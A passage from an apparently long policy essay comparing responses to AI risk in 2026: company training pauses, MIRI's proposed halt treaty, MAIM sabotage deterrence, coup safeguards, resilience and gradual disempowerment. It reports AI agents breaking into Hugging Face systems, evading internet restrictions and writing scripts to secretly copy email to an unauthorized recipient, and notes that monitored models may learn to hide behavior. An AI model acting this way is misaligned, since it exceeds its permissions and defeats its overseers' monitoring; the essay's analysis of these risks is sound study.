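Separating the causes would require them to change one at a time. OpenAI is now training its models to recognize broken tasks and stop. If the break-ins end while the companies compete as hard as before, the earlier training was probably the main problem. If a company knows how to prevent break-ins but drops the precautions whenever a rival gets ahead, competition would be the better explanation. A single year can't settle this, especially when several precautions changed at once.

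Not every incident will have the same cause. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that this behavior was a side effect of the safety training that teaches models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

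### What companies did about it

The second set of events began before the break-ins. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). This is unusually direct evidence for the systemic account, because the new policy makes Anthropic's caution depend on how close its rivals are.

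Several companies then slowed down anyway. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and alignment, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said these steps came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research." According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the reinforcement learning pause lasted two weeks, and the large run restarted on August 28. Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after another agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet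 curbs* (2026).

Between these pauses, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it. Neither company made a similar commitment to slow down alone.

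### Did competition prevent restraint?

OpenAI did stop some of its most valuable work, so the Hindustan Times article goes too far in saying that AI companies routinely call for slowing down but never seem to follow through. But OpenAI's pauses were partial, and each followed a failure in its own systems.

This pattern fits the version of the two-developer game in which unsafe AI hurts the developer who built it. A company whose agents are taking over its own computers has a selfish reason to stop, even if its rivals continue. The game gives less reason to expect a pause when the danger falls mostly on other people, or when nothing has gone visibly wrong. None of the 2026 pauses tests either case.

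It is harder to say whether competition shortened the pauses. OpenAI says work resumed as new controls came into use. Outsiders can't tell whether two weeks was enough for the most urgent repairs or was as long as the company was willing to wait.

At least one person with inside knowledge thinks the companies haven't done enough. In September Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI committee with the final say over releases, wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). By November he was saying AI companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

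His argument for stopping early is itself about competition. He told Patel that AI companies aren't secure enough to keep a very powerful model, or the methods for building it, from leaking or being stolen. If a company discovered a danger at that point and delayed its release, a less careful rival might obtain the same technology, so a pause would be riskiest when it was most needed.

Scott Alexander makes a different case against one company stopping alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, but he gives no calculation for that figure. The company's researchers would probably move to competitors and cloud providers would sell its computing power to someone else, so progress might even speed up. But he is describing a company that stops developing AI for good,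 and researchers are unlikely to resign over two weeks without a training run. This difference may be one reason the companies managed short pauses and didn't attempt long ones.

Alexander would rather have companies publicly promise to pause if all their competitors do. Protesters led by Michael Trazzi have marched on AI companies' headquarters to demand this, and Alexander notes that some chief executives have informally said something like it. How executives respond is evidence about which account is right. A leader who simply wants to build AI as fast as possible should refuse even a conditional pause, while one who feels trapped by competitors should gladly accept it but reject an unconditional one. Anthropic's new policy and Amodei's essay both seem closer to what the second kind of leader would write.

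But it is weak evidence, because a conditional promise requires nothing of a company as long as someone else refuses. War on the Rocks warns that calls to pace AI development could become "performative restraint". A better test would be whether companies accept inspections that let rivals check that they have stopped, and pay for them before everyone has agreed.

The pressure on companies also changed during the year, and not all of it came from rivals. The thezvi post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports a national poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development. An engineer at Google resigned because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Members of Congress who had been hard to reach crowded into a meeting with MIRI's Nate Soares to ask how much time was left. If voters or employees punish a company for racing, its incentives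 change even with the same competitors. But the post also includes a ranking by the pollster David Shor that placed AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime, even after a sharp rise.

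## When do organizations turn to alignment, a halt or deterrence?

The company pauses of 2026 were voluntary, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Many safety nonprofits want something more reliable, and what they ask for depends partly on what they think causes the risk. Those that blame the aims of AI systems will want research on how to change those aims. If the research won't be finished in time, the next option is to stop building the systems. If rival countries won't agree to stop, they can still threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

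People who agree about the cause of the risk can still choose different responses, because they can disagree about how much time is left. Christiano directs the alignment research at ARC, but he also thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down more sharply later (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

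### What alignment research can fix

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety report, by Shah and colleagues, comes from a company rather than a nonprofit, but it shows how a response to AI risk follows from an account of its cause. It describes two lines of defense. First, the developer tries to train a model that doesn't pursue misaligned goals. Because people struggle to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, the developer uses AI to help them, trains the model on their judgments, and looks for situations where the training might not carry over. Second, the developer assumes that these measures may have failed, so it treats the model as an untrusted insider, limits what it can access and monitors what it does.

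The two lines can interfere with each other. A model penalized for what a monitor finds may learn to hide its behavior, so developers may want to keep the monitor's findings out of training.

Alignment research is the right kind of remedy for a tax office whose AI wears taxpayers down to close cases, because a better-trained AI would stop doing it. It would also benefit a president with robot soldiers, by making the soldiers obey more reliably. It could still help against a secretly captured AI system, because auditors who look for hidden goals can also look for hidden loyalties. It would help much less with a treasury that no longer needs its citizens' taxes, because every AI system there may already be doing what its ministry wants.

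Although Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside, they expect better alignment to help governments hold models to "fuzzy specifications". A law against misleading customers, for example, can't list every misleading sentence. A regulator can apply it to an AI sales agent only if developers know how to train a model to meet such a vague standard. Legislators would still have to pass the law, and competing companies would have an interest in weakening it.

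The plan also depends on an assumption that MIRI rejects. Shah and colleagues expect AI to improve without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research, so developers can test their methods on systems only somewhat weaker than the next ones. They leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work. MIRI expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure, which would make earlier tests a poor guide.

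### Why MIRI wants a halt

MIRI doubts that alignment research will succeed in time. In *The Problem* (2024), its researchers say they wouldn't rule out AI more capable than any human arriving within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

Scher and colleagues think a reader can support a halt without sharing this pessimism. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would be enough to justify one, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. The comparison is fair about the size of the danger, but a precaution at a power station doesn't close the whole industry for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would also deprive people of whatever good the forbidden AI would have done.

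One objection is that AI could do the alignment research itself, as Tom Davidson hoped. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that systems capable of solving it would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need those systems to be already aligned or safely controllable, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of either. They accept that the approach might work but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

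They also argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, a ban on training comes too late, and inspectors would also have to control how people run models.

### What the agreement would forbid

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join later. It would limit computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs during training.

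| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and a new international technical body monitors it |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for narrow safety or medical purposes |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
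| Research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier | Restricted or prohibited |

These limits are strict by the standards of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the maximum, and developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

The chip limit supports the training limit by slowing down cheaters. As a rough estimate, 16 hidden H100s, worth about $500,000 in total and each performing 10^15 useful operations per second, would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but take about two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations.

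Better algorithms would undermine this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^21, well below the monitoring threshold, and the hidden cluster could train it in three days. Some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, may alone have been worth about two years of ordinary progress. This is why the agreement restricts research, although Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

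Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a similar limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Chips would report their use to an international agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved. But a limit that fell threefold every year would eventually apply to ordinary home computers, and MIRI would restrict research partly to avoid having to police them.

### How inspectors would verify it

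AI chips are easier to monitor than software because a few companies control their production. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Finding chips that people already own is harder. Governments would check sales records, electricity use and intelligence reports, and then move the large clusters into monitored facilities.

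Verifying the research limits would depend more on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so inspectors could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. A few skilled people working quietly could still escape notice, and Scher and colleagues admit they can't predict how well the safeguards would work.

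Enforcement would start with an inquiry, which a country would have to answer within five days. The agreement's Executive Council could then impose more monitoring, require the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries could carry out limited cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. They would have to explain their reasons publicly and end the attacks once the forbidden work stopped. A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

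The initial council consists of the United States and China and decides unanimously, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself. The agreement still lets countries act on credible evidence, so the last safeguard against either of the two is the other's willingness to attack.

### How a halt deals with competition

MIRI blames misaligned AI for the danger, but it attributes the rush to build such AI to competition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

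A halt also makes sense on the systemic account. In the two-developer game, replacing one reckless developer changes little, but an agreement that binds both removes the advantage of racing. Someone who doubts that AI will ever seek power could support a halt for this reason alone. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might also want progress on unemployment and power concentration before lifting the restrictions.

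But a halt stops new capabilities and leaves existing AI in use. The agreement explicitly permits narrow uses such as industrial automation, so companies could go on replacing workers wherever present systems were good enough. If the imagined country's ministries had already automated most of their work, a halt would keep that arrangement in place. A halt would prevent gradual disempowerment only to the extent that disempowerment requires better AI than already exists.

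A halt could also concentrate power in governments, which would track researchers and control the largest collections of chips. Scher and colleagues accept this risk and argue that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. Their argument is strongest if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would live under the new surveillance for years without avoiding an immediate danger.

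The bigger obstacle is that no government has agreed to anything like this. When Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026, they still said the political will didn't exist. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" and thinks China sees no way to slow down while it is slightly behind. MIRI would start with smaller steps, including a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could then notify each other of major training runs and negotiate binding limits later.

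### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI, assume that rivals won't trust each other. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival's bid to dominate the world through AI. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

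Suppose one country is about to build superintelligence. It could dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the prospect of this may discourage the country from trying.

The threat is credible because large AI projects are easy to damage. Their data centers are hard to hide underground because they are so big and give off so much heat, and many companies have weak security. A rival could begin with a cyberattack and move to physical attacks if that failed. Under the proposal, countries would try to prevent a wider war by explaining in advance how they would escalate, making their AI projects more visible to each other, and building data centers away from cities.

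The strategy has support beyond its three authors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's Center, issued a *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, urging policymakers to put the strategy into practice.

Deterrence fits a systemic diagnosis of relations between countries, because any state in the leader's position would frighten its rivals. But the threatened attack targets one project, much as someone with an agent-centered view would remove one dangerous system.

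### How likely does sabotage have to be?

The two-developer game gives a rough answer if the players are countries. The payoffs are still 3 each if both are careful and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose that a racing project is sabotaged with probability *p*, and that sabotage leaves its target with −2 whatever the other country does.

Racing against a careful rival then yields an average of 4(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 4 − 6*p*. Being careful yields 3, so it is better than racing when *p* is greater than 1/6. Against a racing rival, racing yields 1 − 3*p* and being careful yields 0, so being careful is better when *p* is greater than 1/3. Between these two values, each country does best by copying the other, and both may still race because neither trusts the other to be careful.

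Now suppose saboteurs also hit 20% of careful projects by mistake. Being careful against a careful rival brings only 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2, or 2 points, so racing is worthwhile at a higher risk than before.

| Racing stops paying when the chance of sabotage exceeds | No mistaken attacks | 20% of careful projects hit by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Against a careful rival | 1/6, or about 17% | 1/3, or about 33% |
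| Against a racing rival | 1/3, or about 33% | 7/15, or about 47% |

Even when both countries are careful, the mistakes reduce what they get by a third. If saboteurs can't distinguish careful projects from racing ones and hit both equally often, racing always brings more than being careful, unless every project is certain to be hit. Under these assumptions, more accurate targeting matters more than a greater willingness to attack.

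The result also depends on how much sabotage harms the target. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, object that a country hit by sabotage loses its AI program, which is roughly what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. In the game, sabotage would then leave the target with 0 instead of −2. Racing against a careful rival would stop being worthwhile once the risk of sabotage reached 1/4. Racing against a racing rival would be worthwhile at any risk short of certainty, because sabotage would leave a country no worse off than falling behind.

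Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sabotage can help even when it fails to deter. The racing country has to spend money protecting its project, which slows it down, and threats tied to the riskiest methods might push it toward safer ones. If it continues anyway, its rivals know how determined it is and can escalate. Escalation makes the consequences of racing worse than losing a program, but it does so by bringing the countries closer to war.

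### Could rivals tell what to attack?

AI Frontiers, which the Center for AI Safety funds and Hendrycks edits, published a substantial criticism of Hendrycks's deterrence idea in Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Arnold thinks satellites and spies can count chips and data centers more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek used much less infrastructure than leading American developers to produce R1, and senior US officials said they were surprised when it was released in January 2025.

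A country could therefore attack a rival that was only buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it could miss a breakthrough and act too late. Arnold also warns that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology. If each side expects the other to attack on weak evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that countries would be suspicious anyway, and the measures they propose could reduce mistakes. But a policy of attacking based on observations depends much more on their accuracy than a policy of waiting does. Even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the company.

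### Where would the red line be?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* states the usual requirements for deterrence. A country needs a clear red line that it can monitor and has communicated to its rivals. It also needs the ability and the will to act when someone crosses that line. An example of a red line is a ban on training a model with a certain level of hacking ability.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a different line, the point at which AI does AI research entirely by itself. They think this is the most likely route to a decisive lead, because such systems could quickly design better successors. MIRI's David Abecassis, who co-wrote the halt proposal, fears that the process could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and suggest that countries could use monitoring to agree on earlier limits if needed.

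They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. US generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid.

That example supports their general point but fits AI research poorly, because everybody can see when a power grid fails. AI may take over research gradually, inside companies, and people at the same company could disagree about whether it had become fully autonomous. A vague red line deters only if both sides can tell roughly when they are approaching it.

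### Would sabotage lead to war?

A formal comparison with nuclear deterrence appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Let *V* be the value of winning a nuclear first strike, π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage if it doesn't, and *I* a cost that the attacker pays either way. Striking is worthwhile only when *V* is greater than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

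If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and π is one half, the prize must be worth more than 102. If π falls to one tenth because the enemy has hidden its missiles well, the prize must be worth more than 910. A secure second strike therefore makes waiting attractive. According to the paper, a race to AGI offers no such protection, because a country that wins with aligned AI can prevent the loser from striking back. If the winner's AI is misaligned, the loser suffers the disaster too, so staying out of the race doesn't keep a country safe.

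Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to comparisons with nuclear deterrence, which is that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation because rivals act before the leader has finished. For the same reason, they reject Wildeford and Delaney's objection, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, that retaliation and identifying the attacker would be less reliable than with nuclear weapons. But relying on early action makes the detection problem more serious, because a country has to trust its estimate of what a rival is about to do instead of waiting until it has clearly been attacked.

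Hendrycks and Khoja see US action against Iran's nuclear program as the closer historical parallel. It shows that a strong country may attack a weaker one to stop a dangerous technology. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons, so an American attack on a Chinese data center would be much riskier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that past sabotage has mostly happened during wars, and asks whether leaders would go through with it.

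Kluth thinks the race is becoming more like the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The two-country game would become Chicken if racing together were disastrous, say −5 each. A country would then prefer to be careful if it knew its rival would race, but would still want to race against a careful rival, so each would have a reason to look reckless. A sabotage risk above 1/6 would remove the temptation to race against a careful rival, provided both sides believed in the risk and nobody attacked by accident.

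*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence raises the risk of military escalation, but that an unrestricted race does too. Deterrence could also give researchers more time for technical safety work, though probably not indefinitely, because better algorithms and chips would make dangerous projects harder to stop. The paper also warns that if countries need AI that strongly favors their own side and polices rivals, they may train systems more inclined to seek power, which would make alignment harder.

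Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect the standoff to last forever either. They hope it will hold for some years, until countries can replace it with arrangements they can verify.

### Where deterrence and a halt overlap

MIRI's halt and the Center for AI Safety's deterrence have more in common than their names suggest. *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, cites MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." The halt proposal also permits attacks as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. MIRI agrees, which is why much of its proposal concerns chips and inspectors.

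MIRI disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about what countries should do first and how much AI development to allow. MIRI wants an agreement before anyone trains a dangerous system, with limits below what companies already do. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the fear of sabotage to push countries toward inspections and perhaps a treaty. Under their approach, countries could keep improving AI until then as long as they didn't try for dominance. This approach can start without a treaty, but it gives countries much less warning if the dangerous point comes earlier than expected.

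### What deterrence does about slow drift at home

MAIM is meant to stop sudden bids for dominance, and *Superintelligence Strategy* includes measures to protect data centers that only run ordinary AI services. A country could stay below every red line while its companies replaced workers and its politicians let AI draft the laws. No foreign government would attack the imagined country for no longer listening to its taxpayers, and a rival might even be pleased to see it weaken.

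Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how society could gradually hand decisions to AI until people no longer had effective control. In his own selection argument, Hendrycks explains why competition might cause this. But sabotage has no obvious target when thousands of organizations each hand over a small part of their work.

Deterrence could help indirectly, because governments that are less afraid of a rival's sudden breakthrough might feel less pressure to automate their ministries and armies quickly. But the strategy has two other parts, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and making the country more competitive. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, competitiveness includes putting AI into weapons, intelligence work and military command. Kulveit and colleagues would see that as a step toward a state that no longer needs its soldiers.

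The same part of the strategy calls for policies to soften the economic disruption from automation so that it doesn't cause political instability. Payments to people who lose their jobs might keep the country calm, but they wouldn't restore citizens' lost influence.

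## When do organizations turn to spreading power or building resilience?

A halt and a threat of sabotage both require somebody to decide who may build AI. Some organizations fear that whoever decides would abuse their authority, so they want to spread power more widely. Others expect capable AI to become widely available no matter what governments decide, so they work on resilience, a society's ability to avoid, withstand and repair harm from AI already in use.

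"Spreading power" can mean different things. Forethought wants to stop a small group from seizing the state. Drago and Laine, who described the intelligence curse, want ordinary people to stay useful enough that companies and governments still have a reason to look after them. A robot army that refused illegal orders would serve Forethought's goal but wouldn't help an accountant whose employer no longer needs her.

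### How to make a coup harder

Forethought's report on coups proposes a check for each of the dangers it describes. It recommends establishing, before anyone buys robot soldiers, that they must put the law before the president. AI companies would require their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, both in their models' rules and in their contracts with governments. Governments would add rules for official use that bar their AI from serving a party's interests, require armies to buy from several suppliers, and prevent any single person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup.

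Having several suppliers can lower or raise the risk. Suppose each supplier's robots have a 10% chance of obeying an illegal order, independently of the others. A president with one supplier has a 10% chance of success. With four suppliers, the chance falls to 0.01% if the president needs the robots from all of them, but rises to 34% if the robots from any one supplier are enough because the rest stand aside. The risk therefore depends on whether the other robots would defend parliament or only decline to attack it.

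To guard against secret loyalties, Forethought wants auditors to examine models, their training data and the code used to train them. It also wants security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with a model. The auditors, rather than the company, would need to choose what to examine. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation into the Hugging Face attack. If a company did the same for an audit of secret loyalties, an executive who had planted one would have a strong reason to keep the scope narrow.

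To prevent exclusive access, Forethought recommends that companies share their most capable systems with several independent groups and disclose how they use their computing power. A legislature with the same AI as the president could use it to search a defense plan for illegal orders. Forethought also advises against merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce some other risk.

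None of this would change much in the imagined country, where the ministries obey the law and no one secretly controls an AI system. The treasury would still get its money from automated companies.

### How to keep people useful

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine call the three parts of their plan avert, diffuse and democratize.

They begin with preventing catastrophes because they expect that a large AI-enabled attack would lead governments to centralize control of AI, and they doubt that whoever held that control would ever give it up. Their measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, checking wastewater for new pathogens, and using AI to rewrite old, insecure software. They also support alignment research. Governments would fund the work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.

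"Diffusing" AI means building tools that make workers more productive and getting those tools to as many people as possible. The accountant might adapt a model to her own cases and run it on her own computer, so the AI company never sees her data. She could then serve more clients without sharing what she knows. Later, when AI does nearly all her work better than she can, she might direct a system trained to follow her judgment in detail. The state would tax the system's earnings as her income. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets, sitting on boards or serving as executives.

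The measures to "democratize" are mostly about institutions:

- AI advocates that can tell lawmakers in detail what a population thinks
- AI auditors that check confidential records without revealing them
- faster courts and legislatures, so that a president using AI can't outrun them
- stricter laws on campaign finance and corruption
- a public fund that owns part of highly automated companies and pays citizens a fixed percentage

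Drago and Laine want to prolong the period in which people can compete with AI, so that more of them can acquire skills and property before it ends. In 2025, they estimated from METR's measurements that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time, and they expected AI to take longer to become capable of vaguer work.

That estimate now looks too slow. When it was made, the long-run trend was for the length of these tasks to double about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's 80% measure. If the estimate assumed the older rate, the same progress at the newer rate would take a little over four years and arrive around 2029.

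Drago and Laine's commercial example is also dated. They pointed to Cursor, then the fastest-growing AI startup, whose coding tool leaves a human programmer in charge. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to cut off Cursor's access to its models because SpaceX had bought the company (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). A tool can therefore keep programmers in charge of their work while its maker depends on a supplier that can withdraw access. Open models, which Drago and Laine support, partly address this dependence because people can run them themselves.

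The bigger difficulty, which Drago and Laine describe themselves, is that an employer who can replace an accountant for less than her salary has a reason to do it, however good her tools are. They accept that fully independent AI may be more competitive in the long run. Their plan would therefore only slow the drift toward replacing workers, and its lasting value would depend on what people managed to secure in the meantime.

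### How to live with AI that has already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), GovAI's best-known work on resilience, starts from the falling cost of training AI, which also troubles MIRI. The paper notes that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. MIRI would restrict the research that makes training cheaper, but Bernardi and colleagues think that supervising ever smaller developers would be impractical and undesirable.

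Safeguards inside the models can also fail. Some developers leave them out, small teams can cheaply remove them from downloadable models, and thieves can steal a developer's private model. Safeguards also block good uses. An AI that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation as a complement. They define it as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. They compare it to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions.

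In their framework, someone uses AI in a risky way, this causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Society can try to avoid the risky use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the damage. One of their examples is the loss of control to AI decision-makers, which can happen without anyone intending harm if institutions rely on AI simply because it seems more efficient.

Take a benefits office that lets AI decide 100,000 claims a year. If it wrongly rejects 5% of them, 5,000 people lose money they are owed. The office could respond at each stage (the numbers are invented):

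- **Avoid:** A law keeps AI away from difficult claims until it has passed trials, much as new drugs must. The AI now decides 40,000 claims and wrongly rejects 2,000.
- **Defend:** A person must review each rejection before it takes effect, and whistleblowers have legal protection. The reviewers catch three quarters of the mistakes, which leaves 500.
- **Remedy:** Judges hear appeals and restore the money in four cases out of five, which leaves 100. If the AI keeps failing, a government agency can remove it from the job, as competition authorities undo harmful corporate decisions. The office also shares its records of mistakes so that other offices can look for the same pattern.

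This leaves out any mistakes that human clerks make on the other 60,000 claims. But the effects of the steps multiply, so several mediocre steps can together remove most of the harm. Drago and Laine endorse this approach and compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, where the next slice usually covers a hole in the one before it.

Safeguards can also fail together. If the reviewers and judges all rely on the same AI, they will approve its mistakes, and 2,000 people will go without their money instead of 100. The systemic account gives a reason to expect this, since courts would automate for the same reasons as the benefits office.

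Resilience also takes time. Bernardi and colleagues define it as society's capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. They acknowledge that governments took decades to act against smoking after people understood the harm. AI changes faster, and some of its damage might be permanent. They suggest that companies release new models in stages to give everyone else time to prepare. They also want governments to encourage AI companies to develop AI for defense and give others access to it.

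Later work has extended the idea without doing much to test it. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) assesses how well prepared a society is, because tests of a model alone can't show how much harm it would do there. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become permanent, so a country should count the benefits that remain after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. That gives even a government preoccupied with competition a selfish reason to invest in resilience. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested."

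GovAI also works on risk management at leading AI developers, which its *Annual Report 2025* lists as one of its main areas. This includes outside reviews of whether developers comply with their own commitments or the rules.

Organizations can build resilience without agreeing on what causes AI risk. The benefits office can use the same reviewers whether its AI learned the wrong goal, serves a corrupt minister or merely does its job badly. Resilience therefore appeals to people who are unsure which account is right. It is least useful against a successful takeover, because nobody would be left in a position to carry out the remedy.

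### Four remedies for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies aimed at drift itself, starting with measurement. Economists already track how much of national income goes to workers and how much to owners of capital, and Kulveit and colleagues would count AI's share separately. They would also track how much money AI spends unsupervised, what proportion of major company decisions it makes, and how much of what people watch and read comes from it. The complexity of new laws could roughly indicate whether citizens can still understand them.

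Such numbers are easy to manipulate. If a regulator counts the decisions that a human approved, a company can hire someone to approve every decision without reviewing it. A government may also not want accurate numbers if it prefers machines that obey to citizens who argue.

Governments could also limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI may own, and taxing the revenue it generates to support people and subsidize their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Each limit means forgoing something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more companies gain by evading the limit. Countries have the same incentive to avoid limits, so if only some restrict AI, people could end up with the least power in the strongest economies.

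Drago and Laine also want to ban ownership by AI, but this leaves another gap because a human board can own everything on paper while AI makes all the decisions. The firms that dropped oversight in the earlier model would comply with such a ban and still outgrow their competitors.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose strengthening people's influence directly. Democratic procedures could become faster and more representative. People would have to be able to understand laws and official decisions without an AI's help. Each person might have an AI delegate that argues for their interests as fast as other machines operate. Markets in which people bet on the results of a proposed policy could help voters see problems earlier.

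More direct control isn't always better, though. If AI-made culture has changed what voters want, a direct democracy passes that change on to the state with nothing to slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think researchers must first work out what it would mean for a very large system to serve the people in it.

Their last remedy, system-wide alignment, addresses this. They also call it "ecosystem alignment", and it would apply to a whole civilization of people, institutions and AI systems. They expect it to draw on fields such as ecology and institutional economics, but admit that nobody has a compelling picture of what success would look like.

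In their summary, they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment" and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough. But they believe people can still intervene.

A few months later, one of the co-authors published a list of research projects. Some are practical:

- Find good indicators of human influence, and work out how to act on them without people gaming them.
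- Simulate hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them, and whether they can escape a bad arrangement that no single agent can change.
- Study how power moved after earlier changes such as the printing press.
- Build economic models that don't assume property rights will hold.
- Create tests that reward AI for working well with people, since most current ones reward it for working alone.

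The co-author thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of these projects in 10 to 20 hours, a sign of how little anyone has done. The same list includes a much harder project, a formal theory of how a society and its members shape each other. The co-author's best guess was that solving it would have to wait for help from early, aligned AGI. If so, part of the remedy for drift depends on alignment research succeeding first.

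The co-author also warned against treating competition as the whole problem. A technology can make people act against their own interests without giving anyone an advantage, as some drugs do. A world government that ended all competition would still have officials who flatter their superiors and politicians who buy votes.

### Would more developers make people safer?

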